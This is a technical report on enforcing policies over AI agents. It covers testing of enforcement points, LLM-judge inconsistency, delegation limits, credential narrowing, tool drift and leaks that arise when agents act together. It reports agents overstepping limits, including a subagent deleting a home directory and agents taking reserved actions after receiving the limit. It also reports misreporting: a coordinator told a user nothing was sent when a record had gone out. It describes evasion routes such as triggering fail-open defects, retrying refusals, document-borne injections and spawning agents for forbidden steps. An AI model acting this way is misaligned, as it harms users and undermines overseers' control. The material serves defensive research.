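The 1,865 comparisons produced no differences, and all three runs gave the same results. This agreement is less surprising than it sounds, because the enforcement points share one decision point that ignores their names. Shaw also sent all 1,540 cases changing only the name of the enforcement point, and the answers stayed the same. A disagreement can therefore come only from the code that translates the action or carries out the answer.

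The hook could not carry 77 per cent of the cases, but most of this gap came from the test software. Shaw's adapter for the hook presented every tool as an MCP tool, so it never supplied a file path or network destination. This accounts for 857 of the hook's 1,188 missing cases. A similar problem with the gateway's adapter accounts for 878 of the gateway's 1,195. The proxy's 367 missing cases all come from real limits of the proxy. Even so, the perfect agreement for the hook and the gateway covers less than a quarter of the cases, and hardly any that test destinations.

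The payroll rule depends on a call's destination. When a call arrives without one, Oathpost's decision point marks any rule about network destinations as "not applicable" and allows the call, even if the rule permits only approved addresses. The wrapper, the gateway and the hook all produce this result, so the company could pass Shaw's test and still send the overtime file to anyone. Shaw advises operators to confirm that every rule they rely on can take effect at each enforcement point they deploy.

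The times in the table come from the 77 cases that all four enforcement points could carry, and they include the time taken to write the audit record. Shaw measured them on one laptop, so they are useful mainly for comparing the enforcement points with each other. The gateway took more than twice as long as the wrapper, but a tenth of a second is a small delay for an e-mail.

Shaw built the system, wrote its tests and generated the extra cases, using synthetic requests and a policy written for the experiment. The experiment did not involve a coding agent. It is stronger evidence for the method than for any claim about other products.

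### How fail-open and fail-closed settings changed the result

All five cases without a decision came from one defect in the hook. A check that ran before translation could not process certain valid inputs and wrongly treated them as too large, so the hook stopped without consulting the decision point. The wrapper, the gateway and the proxy forwarded the same calls to the decision point, which denied them.

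When Shaw ran the hook by itself in a fail-closed session, it refused the calls. That was safe, but the hook gave the wrong reason and left no decision record. It would also have refused a harmless call containing the same kind of input. In a fail-open session, the hook returned no verdict and added one to a count of missing records. The call would then have gone to the coding agent's own permission system, which might have stopped it, but Shaw did not test that step.

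Companies usually choose fail-open with outages in mind, but an agent can trigger the hook's defect deliberately because it writes the arguments of its own calls. An agent under an attacker's control could decide when the policy applies by including an input that the hook cannot process. Shaw therefore recommends changing Oathpost's fail-open default for every role whose rules it is supposed to enforce. He also suggests that developers look first at size limits and similar checks that run before the decision point. Each check is built on its own assumptions about which inputs are valid, and perhaps nobody has compared these with what the decision point accepts.

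### Faults that matching decisions conceal

Shaw then deliberately broke the enforcement points to see what his tests would detect. He used ten kinds of fault, such as forwarding a call that the decision point had denied. The tests detected all 2,660 combinations of case and fault in which the fault could make a difference. The faults came from the system's own list, so this result shows only that the tests catch faults Shaw had thought of.

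Shaw's more useful result is that comparing requests reveals faults that comparing decisions misses. In 217 cases, he removed the arguments from the request sent to the decision point. In 97 of them the decision stayed the same because no rule depended on the missing arguments, and he detected the fault only by comparing the recorded request with the original call. When he removed the destination from 131 proxy requests, comparing outcomes exposed 46 of the faults, while comparing requests exposed all 131. An enforcement point that loses the recipient of an e-mail can work correctly for months and then fail when the company adds a rule about recipients.

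Shaw also made 149 small changes to the enforcement points' own code, and the tests missed 73 of them. Many of the missed changes had no effect that mattered, but they revealed at least one real gap in the tests. The original 186 cases would not have detected it if either the gateway or the proxy had stopped reporting whose authority an agent was acting under.

### Why two engines can share an error

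Oathpost also checks its decision point by evaluating each request with two policy engines, one written in Python and the other the Open Policy Agent. If they disagree about which rules the request breaks, the system returns no decision. Cedar's developers use a related method during testing, comparing its engine with a formal model on random inputs.

To measure how much this catches, Shaw made 350 changes, one at a time, to the engines and their shared code. Of the 343 altered versions that loaded, 228 made the engines disagree on at least one case. 86, or 25 per cent, passed every test, though some of those changes were harmless.

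Two engines help only where they are independent. Oathpost's engines use the same helper code to interpret network addresses and file paths. If that code mistakes an outside address for one of the company's own, both engines apply the payroll rule correctly to the wrong value and return "allow". Shaw tested 108 altered versions of the shared code. The engines disagreed in 51 of them. In five others they agreed on a wrong answer, which Shaw noticed only because a person had written down the right one. Another 38 passed every test.

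The comparison also leaves out changes to a call's arguments, such as the removal of a secret key, because only the Python engine produces them. Seven of the altered versions got these changes wrong, and the running system would still have returned a decision. A second engine also cannot correct a bad rule, because both engines apply the same policy. For the payroll rule, somebody needs to write test cases with known answers, including at least one e-mail that the system must block.

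### Rules that a language model judges

Differential testing works well on Oathpost because its engines give the same answer every time. Some newer products do not have this property. Google's semantic governance policies, which were in preview in November 2026, let an administrator write a rule in plain English. According to Google Cloud, a language model then applies the rule as written each time an agent proposes a tool call:

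1. The Agent Gateway, which is the enforcement point, intercepts the model's response before it reaches the agent.
2. It looks up the rules for that agent and sends them to the policy engine with the proposed call and the conversation so far.
3. The judge model checks that the call is consistent with what the user asked for and that it complies with the rules.
4. If either check fails, the agent receives a denial message in place of the call.

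*Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Google's example of a finance agent whose one rule is that unreleased quarterly results may go only to company addresses. The judge allows an e-mail to the controller and denies one to an outside investor. When a document contains hidden instructions to delete draft messages, the judge also blocks the deletion, because the user never asked for it.

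Such rules could partly solve the problem of inconsistent records. A judge can probably match `to` in one e-mail tool with `recipient` in another, while a fixed rule needs each tool's exact field name. Google's service also applies the same rules to agents that use models from several providers.

But a judge still can't use facts it hasn't been given. For example, it probably couldn't recognise an unlabelled spreadsheet as payroll data from the file name alone. Google advises administrators to include the facts a rule depends on, such as the date of an earnings release, in the agent's instructions.

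Coverage also remains a problem, because some calls get no verdict. The example in Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* uses a fail-closed setting, but that is unlikely to help when the gateway never forwards a request to the judge. This happens if the gateway's configuration omits the web path that an agent uses to reach its model. The service also does not evaluate streamed responses, which a model sends piece by piece.

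### Whether a judge gives the same verdict twice

The Google engineer who announced the service wrote that verdicts "may vary", and recommended reviewing them in a trial mode that logs decisions without blocking anything. Turning off a model's random choice of words does not fully remove the variation. In an experiment with model defences, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) found that 6.3 per cent of responses changed when the researchers repeated identical prompts with random choice turned off. When two possible next words are almost tied, tiny differences in arithmetic, which depend on the other requests the server is processing, determine which one the model picks, and the rest of the response can then differ.

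The closest evidence on agents' actions comes from *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026), which asked three models to judge 150 proposed actions five times each, with an instruction to require approval for anything dangerous. Repeated runs of the same case agreed only 48.7 to 71.3 per cent of the time, again with random choice turned off.

Judges have been more consistent on other tasks. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 assessed eight times whether agents had admitted to leaving work unfinished, and gave the same verdict every time in 91.1 per cent of 774 cases. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had a Gemini model compare each of 50 pairs of answers ten times, and it gave the same verdict every time for 80 per cent of the pairs. The differences may be due to the models or to how precisely each task defined its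 categories. None of these studies tested Google's service.

An average can also hide very unreliable cases. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that many questions always got the same verdict while others came close to a coin toss, although its judges ran with random sampling turned on. This matters because an agent can retry after a refusal. If a judge denied a borderline e-mail 70 per cent of the time and its verdicts were independent, an agent that tried up to five times would have a 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent, chance of getting it approved. In practice, the conversation given to the judge may include the earlier refusals, which could make it stricter. A safer design would store the refusal and apply it to any identical call.

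The wording of a rule is a further source of disagreement. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, gave judges records of agents' behaviour with a safety policy, then reworded the policy without changing its meaning. They subtracted the variation that occurs anyway:

excess flips = (share of verdicts that change after rewording) − (share that change on an identical rerun)

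For four smaller models, the excess reached 9.1 per cent. For three of them, moving an exception to the front of the policy had the largest effect. A model might therefore apply "payroll data may not leave the company, except to the auditor" differently from a version that mentions the auditor first. A larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, showed no excess, but 31 per cent of the changes in its verdicts were on clear cases where rewording should have made no difference. A company that uses such rules should therefore give every agent exactly the same text rather than let each team write its own.

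The same subtraction would help in testing enforcement points. When a model is the judge, a single difference between the decisions of the laptop's hook and the server's gateway proves little, because the model may judge the same case differently each time. The company would have to send each case through both several times and check whether their decisions differ from each other more often than repeated decisions from either one do.

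Many rules do not need a judge. Databricks' *Custom guardrail examples* recommends a deterministic function for precise, repeatable rules and a model for questions of intent, topic or tone. One of Google's examples, an $80 limit on refunds, is a comparison that any policy engine can make exactly. The payroll rule needs both methods. A fixed rule can block labelled files and outside addresses, while a judge checks messages for paraphrased salary figures. If both must approve an action, an inconsistent judge may miss a paraphrase or hold up legitimate work, but it cannot release a file that the fixed rule has blocked.

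## Keeping limits intact when agents delegate tasks and share tools

Suppose a manager asks the coordinator for a report on last month's overtime for the finance director, and adds that nobody may send it until she has approved it. The coordinator gives the calculations to the coding agent. That agent needs shift hours from a supplier's time-clock app, so it hands this part to the phone agent. The manager's limit can reach these agents in three ways:

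- the coordinator restates it in the task message
- a credential carries it, so that each service can check what the agent presenting the credential may do
- the enforcement points look it up in a policy source that the agents cannot change.

A restated limit works only if every agent repeats it correctly and the last one obeys it. A credential doesn't rely on agents to remember limits, but it contains only the limits someone has written into it. A lookup always uses the original limit, but it requires a connection and a way to identify which task each call belongs to.

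### Limits in task messages

In July 2026, a user asked a Codex agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to clean up one project directory, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe this incident in *MASDRIFT* and measure how often ordinary delegation leads to an action for which the user had withheld permission.

Their benchmark has 600 office tasks in eight fields, such as finance and healthcare. On average, a task has about four steps that the agents must complete and three reserved actions that they must leave until the user approves. In one task, the agents check a queue of vendor payments and draft a batch but must not pay anyone, even though the tools for drafting and paying are both available. None of the tasks contains an attack.

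The researchers compared single agents, networks of two to eight equal peers, and hierarchies in which supervisors divide the work among two to eight workers. They used five models: DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.7 Plus, GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol. These are the averages over the five:

| Structure | Tasks with a reserved action | Tasks fully completed |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.4% | 85.1% |
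| Peer networks | 0.7% | 86.1% |
| Hierarchy, one level of supervisors | 2.7% | 93.9% |
| Hierarchy, two levels | 11.7% | 98.1% |
| Hierarchy, three levels | 19.8% | 98.6% |

Hierarchies finished more of the work but overstepped far more often. The prompts may explain some of this. Supervisors were told to call any relevant tool that was still useful before they finished, and workers were told to use all relevant tools, while peers received neither instruction. The deepest hierarchy made about 69 tool calls per task, compared with about six for a single agent. But reserved actions were roughly 15 times as common per call in the deepest hierarchy, so the number of calls explains only part of the difference.

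A language model then read each run's messages to find where the limit had weakened or disappeared. In 88 per cent of these cases, this happened at the first handoff. However, three-quarters of the cases came from teams led by Sol, and with DeepSeek only 53 per cent happened at the first handoff.

Lost limits do not explain most of the violations. In the deepest hierarchy, Qwen took reserved actions in 33.5 per cent of tasks, but the judge found the limit weakened or missing in only 1.3 per cent. The judge agreed with human labels about 91 per cent of the time, so its errors are unlikely to explain the gap. In most of these runs the workers apparently received the limit and acted anyway, so better summaries would not have helped.

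### A strong lead with cheaper workers

Companies can save money by having a strong model direct cheaper ones. Xu and colleagues tested this by putting Sol in charge of a hierarchy in which every other agent was Nano:

| Team, average over the hierarchies | Limit weakened or missing | Reserved action taken |
|---|---|---|
| Sol only | 46.5% | 1.0% |
| Nano only | 1.7% | 9.4% |
| Sol leading Nano | 50.9% | 24.9% |

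The mixed team did worse than either model did alone. Sol often left the limit out of its instructions to workers, but this did little harm when the workers were also Sol, because they rarely took reserved actions. Nano workers were less cautious, so a company that tested only Sol would have learned almost nothing about this risk. The published token totals imply that the Sol-only runs covered only about 200 of the 600 tasks, but the difference is too large for the smaller number of tasks to explain.

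In one of the mixed team's runs, a user wanted a child's immunisation record prepared for a nurse to review before anything went to the school. Sol told the first team supervisor not to send the record. That supervisor passed on an empty message, and both of its workers sent the record to the school. The other half of the team received the instruction not to send it and only prepared a draft. Sol then told the user that nobody had sent anything.

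### Facts that disappear between agents

Applying a rule may also require a fact that one agent discovers and another needs. Li and Wang (2026), in *Governance at the Boundary*, studied this with 100 variants of bank tasks, such as deciding whether to freeze an account after a possible match with a sanctions list. They compared three arrangements:

- a single agent that does everything
- a pipeline of agents for intake, research and decision, in which each one sees only the previous agent's summary
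- an orchestrator that assigns work to subagents with limited tools and sees only their written reports.

The table shows how often a relevant fact was lost in tasks where it had to pass through two handoffs in the divided arrangements. It counts only runs in which an agent had found the fact.

| Arrangement | Qwen2.5-32B | gpt-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0 of 16 | 0 of 27 |
| Pipeline | 9 of 16 | 1 of 30 |
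| Orchestrator and subagents | 22 of 26 | 1 of 18 |

The lost facts led to both missed checks and false alarms. When Qwen's subagents left out a hidden owner of a company, nobody screened that owner. When they left out details showing that a customer only shared a politician's name, the orchestrator escalated a harmless case.

These results are good evidence that summaries drop facts, at least with a weaker model, but poor evidence about overall compliance. Only 8 of the 596 main runs met all the requirements for success, and many ran out of steps. Even the single agent nearly always failed, so the study cannot show how much worse compliance becomes when several agents share the work. The test for lost facts looked for particular strings, so it may have counted some paraphrases as losses.

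Li and Wang suggest handoffs with fields that no agent may omit. It would be safer still for the enforcement system itself to record important facts, such as the result of a sanctions check, as OpenAgentFlow does with sensitive values.

### Looking a limit up or carrying it along

Xu and colleagues also tested two defences. Both begin with a separate model that reads the user's request and the list of tools, then writes one rule for each tool. A rule has a scope, such as "this week's pending payments", and a stage, which is "now", "after approval" or "never". For each call, the system calculates

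verdict = max(scope level, stage level)

The scope level is 0 if the call fits the scope, 1 if the fit is uncertain and 2 if the call does not fit. The stage level is 0 for "now", 1 for "after approval" and 2 for "never". A result of 0 allows the call, 1 requires the user's confirmation and 2 denies the call.

The Source defence stores these rules outside the team and checks every call against them. The Chain defence sends the rules along with the task, and at each handoff a model may make them stricter. Ordinary code discards any change that would loosen them. The figures below are averages over the peer networks and hierarchies, in the order no defence / Source / Chain.

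| Models | Tasks with a reserved action (%) | Tasks fully completed (%) | Extra tokens, Source / Chain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.5 / 5.1 / 0.0 | 94.0 / 94.7 / 87.5 | 6.6 / 16.2 |
| Qwen | 8.6 / 3.1 / 0.0 | 94.9 / 93.0 / 65.6 | 13.5 / 30.6 |
| Nano | 5.2 / 2.0 / 0.0 | 90.1 / 91.2 / 85.1 | 10.7 / 20.7 |
| Gemini | 7.2 / 5.2 / 0.2 | 84.5 / 80.4 / 73.1 | 14.3 / 38.4 |
| Sol | 0.6 / 0.4 / 0.0 | 94.7 / 93.5 / 86.7 | 13.4 / 40.2 |
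| Sol leading Nano | 12.5 / 2.0 / 0.0 | 94.2 / 89.7 / 57.9 | 19.3 / 42.0 |

Chain prevented nearly every reserved action, but it blocked up to 54.5 per cent of the calls that the tasks required. Source blocked at most 3.5 per cent of those calls. Source's verdicts were right 97.7 to 99.2 per cent of the time, averaged over required and reserved calls.

The violations that remain under Source are mostly due to how the test was run. No user was present, so the software automatically approved every request for confirmation. When the researchers recalculated the results with every confirmation refused, reserved actions fell to 0.1 per cent of tasks or less. Completion dropped by about one point at most, except with Sol, where it dropped by 5.8 points. A real user would approve some requests and refuse others, so the actual rates would probably fall between the two sets of results.

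Source protects what the user asked for, which the company may not allow. For example, the manager could ask for something the payroll rule forbids. An enforcement point therefore needs both the limits set by the user's request and the company's rules, and should allow only what both permit.

### How attenuation works

Chain is one way to apply attenuation, the principle that an agent passes on no more authority than it holds, and usually less. Let A₀ be the set of permissions that the manager grants to the coordinator, and let Rᵢ be what the i-th agent after the coordinator requests. Then

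Aᵢ = Aᵢ₋₁ ∩ Rᵢ

Each set contains only permissions from the set before it, so no later agent can gain a permission that the manager did not grant at the start. For the overtime report, the sets could be as follows.

1. The manager grants the coordinator A₀ = {read overtime file, read shift hours, write report, e-mail colleagues}.
2. The coding agent requests R₁ = {read overtime file, read shift hours, write report, read salary file}.
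3. It receives A₁ = A₀ ∩ R₁ = {read overtime file, read shift hours, write report}. The salary file drops out because the coordinator has no permission to read it in this task.
4. The phone agent requests R₂ = {read shift hours, message supplier}.
5. It receives A₂ = A₁ ∩ R₂ = {read shift hours}.

Conditions work the other way round, because each added condition reduces an agent's authority. If the coordinator's permissions expire at 17:00, the coding agent's may expire at 15:00 but not at 18:00. If the coordinator needs the manager's approval before sending the report, so does every agent below it.

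The phone agent may have a standing login to the supplier's app that lets it send messages, which it needs to do for other jobs. The set A₂ blocks messages only if an enforcement point checks each tap against the current task as well as the login.

The coding agent cannot operate the phone app, but it must hold the permission to read shift hours before it can pass that permission on. Separating the right to use a permission from the right to grant it would avoid this. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes "meta-permissions" that determine which permissions a particular agent may grant to others. It also suggests that an agent unable to judge whether another is trustworthy should ask an external verifier to approve the transfer.

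Attenuation limits each agent's permissions separately, so two agents can still leak data by combining permissions that are harmless on their own. Only a rule about the agents' joint behaviour can prevent this.

### Narrowing a credential online or offline

A credential for a delegated task is usually a token, a short piece of data that a service can check. *RFC 8693*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines a standard way to exchange one token for another through a central server. It extends OAuth, the most common system for giving software limited access to an account.

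The coordinator sends the server its own token, names the service the coding agent needs, and lists the permissions required. The server checks the request against its policy and issues a new token, which is valid for one minute in the standard's main example. The company can refuse or record each handoff, but no handoff can happen while the server is unavailable.

The standard allows the new token to be narrower but doesn't require it, so whether it is narrower depends on how the company configures the server. The new token may also name the agents that handled the task earlier, but a service must treat those names as information only and decide on access from the current agent and the token's main contents. If the company wants to refuse payroll requests that have passed through the phone agent, the server must therefore refuse them before it issues the token. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*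 (McGuinness, 2026) adds that existing standards do not represent such chains of agents consistently across different kinds of token.

Macaroons let the holder of a token narrow it without contacting a server. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, built them on HMAC, a function that computes a short code from a message and a secret key. Without the key, nobody can produce the right code. A payroll service with the secret key K could issue a token with an identifier and the code s₀. Two agents could then add a condition each:

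s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "file = overtime.csv")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "operation = read")

The coordinator adds the first condition and passes the coding agent s₁ but not s₀. The coding agent can add another condition by computing s₂, but it cannot remove the first one, because that would require s₀, which nobody can work out from s₁. The service repeats the calculation from K, compares the result with the code it received, and checks that the request meets every condition.

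A condition can also require fresh proof from another service. The manager's limit could therefore become "show a current approval from the approvals service", which combines a credential with a lookup and means that no agent would have to remember to ask her.

Only a service that knows K can check a macaroon. If several services share K, any of them can also forge tokens. Biscuit, a newer format, avoids this with public-key signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a private key can make. Each agent that narrows a Biscuit adds a signed block of conditions, written in a small logic language.

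| | Token exchange | Macaroon | Biscuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who narrows the token | A central server | The agent holding it | The agent holding it |
| Connection needed to narrow it | Yes | No | No |
| Who can verify it | Depends on the token format | Services with the secret key | Anyone with the public key |

*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) uses Biscuit tokens to carry authority across MCP and A2A. Each token's first block sets the permissions, a spending limit, an expiry time and the maximum number of handoffs. Each later block records the agents involved and the purpose of the handoff, and a block that widens a permission fails verification. Each handoff added 340 to 380 bytes to the token. In a working multi-agent system, AIP added 2.35 milliseconds in total, or 0.086 per cent of the running time. It rejected all 600 attacks in Prakash's own tests.

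Overhead is therefore no reason to avoid narrowed tokens. A bigger problem is that many services don't require one. Prakash cites a 2025 scan by the security firm Knostic, which found no authentication on any of about 2,000 MCP servers. Offline narrowing also makes it harder to withdraw a permission after several agents have passed it on, since no central server tracks who holds a copy.

### Why a valid credential is not enough

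The phone agent has no permission to read salaries, but it can ask the coordinator, which on another task may have one. If the coordinator looks them up and replies, it has become a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives a definition. If R is the set of permitted pairs of user (or agent) and resource, the problem arises when an agent accesses a resource on a user's request and

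(user, resource) ∉ R, but (agent, resource) ∈ R

The coordinator's credential is valid throughout, so the payroll database detects no problem. The remedy is to allow only actions that both the requester and the coordinator have permission to take.

That remedy does not work when the instruction comes from a document. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a user who asks an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text requesting a payment. The orchestrator passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the task was read-only, and the finance agent makes the payment with a valid credential. The user may well have had the right to make that payment, so comparing the user's permissions with the agent's would not reveal the problem. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) recommends that every agent's authority be cryptographically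 traceable to a grant from a person. Here the grant covered only reading and summarising, so attenuation would have stopped the finance agent from paying.

A credential shows who holds it and what the holder may do in general, but not why the agent is making a particular call. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) makes a similar point about frameworks that control which tools an agent has but not how it uses them. If an agent may issue refunds and the framework accepts any amount and destination the model writes, an attacker who can influence the model can choose both. The enforcement point has to check those values against the task, for example by comparing the refund with the original order.

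Agents can also get around their limits by creating other agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that lacks a permission and launches a second agent to do the forbidden step. Attenuation prevents this if the new agent can receive authority only from its creator. It fails if the company automatically gives every new agent a standard login.

### Signing every call

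Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Authenticated Workflows*, combine narrowed authority with a signature on each call. Every agent and every tool has its own keys. A call has the form

(arguments, policy identifier, Sign(K, arguments ‖ policy identifier))

where K is the caller's key and ‖ means that the two items are joined before signing. An enforcement point on the receiving side does three checks before the call runs:

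1. It verifies the signature, which shows who made the call and that nobody has altered it.
2. It confirms that the policy identifier refers to the right policy, so that a caller cannot substitute a weaker one.
3. It evaluates the call under the caller's policy and the resource's policy together. The call must be allowed by both and forbidden by neither, and the stricter of any two numerical limits applies.

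The service also signs its result, and a later rule can require that signature. For example, a rule can allow an export only after signed proof that another tool has anonymised the data.

The system applies these checks where prompts, tool calls, retrieved data and stored context pass from one component to another. It works with nine frameworks and interfaces: MCP, A2A, OpenAI, Claude, LangChain, CrewAI, AutoGen, LlamaIndex and Haystack. Each needs an adapter of 200 to 500 lines of code, but the protocols don't change. If a LangChain agent calls a tool through MCP, both sides verify the call independently.

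In 174 tests, the system stopped every attack and blocked nothing legitimate. Signing took about 0.10 milliseconds and verifying about 0.09. The tests cover only 11 kinds of attack, repeated with different frameworks and settings. Rajagopalan and Rao designed them, and Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, a company in this field. They do not report how often agents completed ordinary work under these policies, a measure on which Chain did badly.

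The guarantees depend on the frameworks and enforcement points being intact and on the central services that store keys and policies being trustworthy. A missing policy adds no restrictions, so if the company forgot to attach one to the payroll database, only the caller's policy would apply. Signatures alone don't solve the confused deputy problem either. An agent that follows a hidden instruction signs the resulting call correctly, so only the policy can stop the call.

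Signatures are most useful when messages are stored before delivery. AWS notes that encrypting a connection does not let the recipient verify a message that has been held in a queue, so it recommends signing the message itself.

### Tools that change after approval

Agents also share tools. Suppose the coordinator gives the coding agent a tool called `get_hours`, which returns overtime records. To apply the right rules, the laptop's enforcement point needs information beyond the tool's name: which server provides the tool, what inputs it accepts, and that its results count as payroll data.

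A malicious server can offer its own tool called `read_file` and receive requests meant for the built-in one, so *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) recommends identifying tools by origin as well as name. The payroll label can also stay behind on the server when the data leaves, and the payroll rule does not apply to unlabeled data. The label should come from the company's own records, because providers can mislabel their tools.

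A tool can also change after someone approves it. *ETDI* (2025) gives the example of a wallpaper tool whose provider later alters it to search the user's documents for financial files and upload them. The tool's name and version number stay the same, so the user is not asked to approve it again.

*SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) reports a less sinister case in a real tool, Desktop Commander. Its command tool originally accepted a command and a time limit. The next release also let the agent choose which shell would run the command. All old calls still worked, but a policy written for one shell was no longer a reliable guide to what a command would do.

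The simplest protection is to store a hash of the approved definition, a short code that changes if the text does, and to ask again whenever it differs. This produces many pointless requests, since developers often change only a description. Ameur and colleagues propose asking only when the change could give the tool more authority. Let S be the old input format and S′ the new one, and let K be the inputs that affect what the tool acts on, where data goes or how the tool runs. The old approval remains valid if

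π_K[S′] ⊆ π_K[S]

where π_K[S] is the set of values that those inputs can take under S. This is attenuation again, applied to successive versions of a tool. By default the method treats every input as one that matters, so a provider cannot evade it by giving a dangerous input an innocent name.

They compared four rules on 604 releases of 39 public MCP servers, published between January 2025 and September 2026:

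| When the user must approve the tool again | Requests |
|---|---|
| Any change to the definition | 2,004 |
| Any change to the input format | 1,197 |
| The new format may allow new values (SchemaCaps) | 645 |
| The change could break old calls | 617 |

The last rule adds nearly as much overhead as SchemaCaps and is much less safe. It silently accepted 412 changes that widened an input, and at least 76 of them affected inputs that carry real authority. Most came from a few servers, so the numbers are weak evidence about MCP servers in general.

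Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight clients and scanners and found none that appeared to ask for fresh approval when a tool's inputs widened, although they could not determine the behaviour of two. A company that shares tools between agents therefore has to add this check itself, preferably in one place, so that an agent on the phone does not keep using a tool definition that was rejected on the laptop.

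Neither SchemaCaps nor a hash of the definition can detect a tool that changes its behaviour while accepting the same inputs. For tools that handle payroll data, the company could run its own copy of the server and review the code before each update. It could use SchemaCaps for its other tools, since people who receive hundreds of approval requests are likely to approve them without reading them.

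### Whether narrowing blocks legitimate work

Chain's results seem to support a natural objection to attenuation, which is that if every handoff removes permissions, some agent will eventually lack one it needs. With Sol leading Nano, completion fell by 36.3 points, a drop few companies would accept.

Much of this loss probably comes from how Chain chose what to remove. At each handoff, a language model narrowed the rules based on the current rules, the subtask, the next agent's role and the list of tools, but without the user's original request. No later handoff could restore a permission that had been wrongly removed. If each handoff wrongly removed a needed permission 10 per cent of the time, the chance of losing it within three handoffs would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. The experiment is strong evidence against letting a model narrow the rules with too little information, but much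 weaker evidence against using subsets that somebody has chosen with knowledge of the whole task.

Choosing those subsets well is still hard. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that software can compute them when it assigns the work, because an agent's task arrives as text that a program can read. But *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* points out that the permissions a task requires depend on the plan. If the coding agent can get shift hours from a file, no agent needs access to the supplier's app. If the file turns out to be incomplete, permissions based on that plan will be too narrow.

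Granting broad access to be safe also has drawbacks. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a vendor's analysis in which accounts used only 1 per cent of their permissions. It also notes that agents often choose a tool with more privileges when a more limited one would do, and proposes that agents consider privilege while planning.

A practical compromise is to let an agent request a permission it lacks from the policy source rather than from the agent that delegated the task. If the coding agent needs to e-mail a colleague about a missing timesheet, the policy source can verify that the manager granted the coordinator this permission and issue a new token. If the phone agent needs to message the supplier, the request has to go to the manager, because her original grant did not include that permission. Automatic restoration weakens attenuation, since an agent under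 an attacker's control could ask for everything in the original grant. The company could limit automatic restoration to low-risk permissions and require a person's approval for anything that involves payroll data.

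## Rules about what several agents do together

Suppose the company's three agents are arranging next month's shifts with a supplier, and every enforcement point works correctly. The coordinator reads the overtime file, as it is allowed to, and gives the figures to the coding agent. The coding agent writes a staffing note in a shared folder. The phone agent, which may message suppliers, copies the note into the supplier's chat. The decision point receives these records:

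| Action | Operation | Data | Destination | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator reads the overtime file | read | payroll | internal | allow |
| Coding agent writes the staffing note | write | payroll | internal | allow |
| Phone agent pastes the note into the chat | send | no label | external | allow |

No single action meets all three conditions of the payroll rule, yet the supplier now has the overtime figures. Attenuation does not prevent this, because each agent stayed within its own permissions. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) treats this kind of leak as a value reaching the wrong recipient, which can happen without a compromised agent or a malicious prompt.

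A payroll label on the note would have stopped this transfer. Labels are less useful when no single message contains anything that needs one. For example, one message might match staff numbers to names and another might match them to salaries. Neither reveals what anyone earns, but a reader with both can work it out.

Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Deny Without Disabling*, state the general point formally. Let z be a protected object, meaning a value or record that agents may use only with permission. Let a₁ to aₘ be the messages and notes that the agents produce, and let R be a function that tries to identify the object in whatever text it receives. The problem arises when

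R({aᵢ}) = ⊥ for every i, but R({a₁, …, aₘ}) = z

where ⊥ means that R identifies nothing. Their simplest example is an access code, 1234, of which one agent contributes 12 and another 34. A check that looks for the complete code in each message will pass both.

### Rules that depend on earlier steps

Some rules can't be enforced by checking only the current action. Suppose a report may leave the company only after the finance director has approved it. She approves it in one run but not in another, and both runs end with an identical call to `send_email`. A function that receives only the call must return the same answer both times, so it will be wrong in one run.

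Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose a general form for rules that take history into account:

π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

A is the agent, P is its path (the steps it has taken so far, with their inputs and outputs), and s\* is the action it proposes. Σ is a shared record of relevant facts about all the company's agents. The result is the probability that the action would break the rule. Ordinary access control is the special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action. The examples in the paper differ in how much history they need:

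| Rule | Uses the agent's earlier steps | Uses the shared record |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's definition has not changed since registration | No | No |
| The agent runs only at permitted hours | No | No |
| A check for personal data comes before any access to it | Yes | No |
| A person approves external actions by high-risk agents | Yes | No |
| External messages are restricted after sensitive reads | Yes | Yes |
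| Data from two separated departments does not mix | Yes | Yes |

The last rule is common in banks. An adviser's agent might read about a pending deal and then ask an agent on the trading side for help. The reply could leave the first agent with information from both sides, even though both agents acted within their permissions.

Kaptein and colleagues point out that a few values, updated after each step, are enough to apply all these rules, so the system does not have to reread the whole path before each action. The values include the highest sensitivity level reached so far, whether a person has given approval, and the number of steps. They are a simple form of session state, the enforcement system's record of what agents have already read and done in a shared task.

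Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, tested a similar rule on a live agent. A calendar task limited how much the agent could disclose in total, though each disclosure was permissible on its own. With no guard, an agent running Qwen3-30B exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action with the purpose of the task made almost no difference, with 20 violations in 60 runs. A guard that kept a running total prevented every violation and blocked nothing in 120 harmless runs. Another model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit, so the size of the problem depends on the model. The test involved only one agent, and a total is harder to keep accurate when several agents add to it at once.

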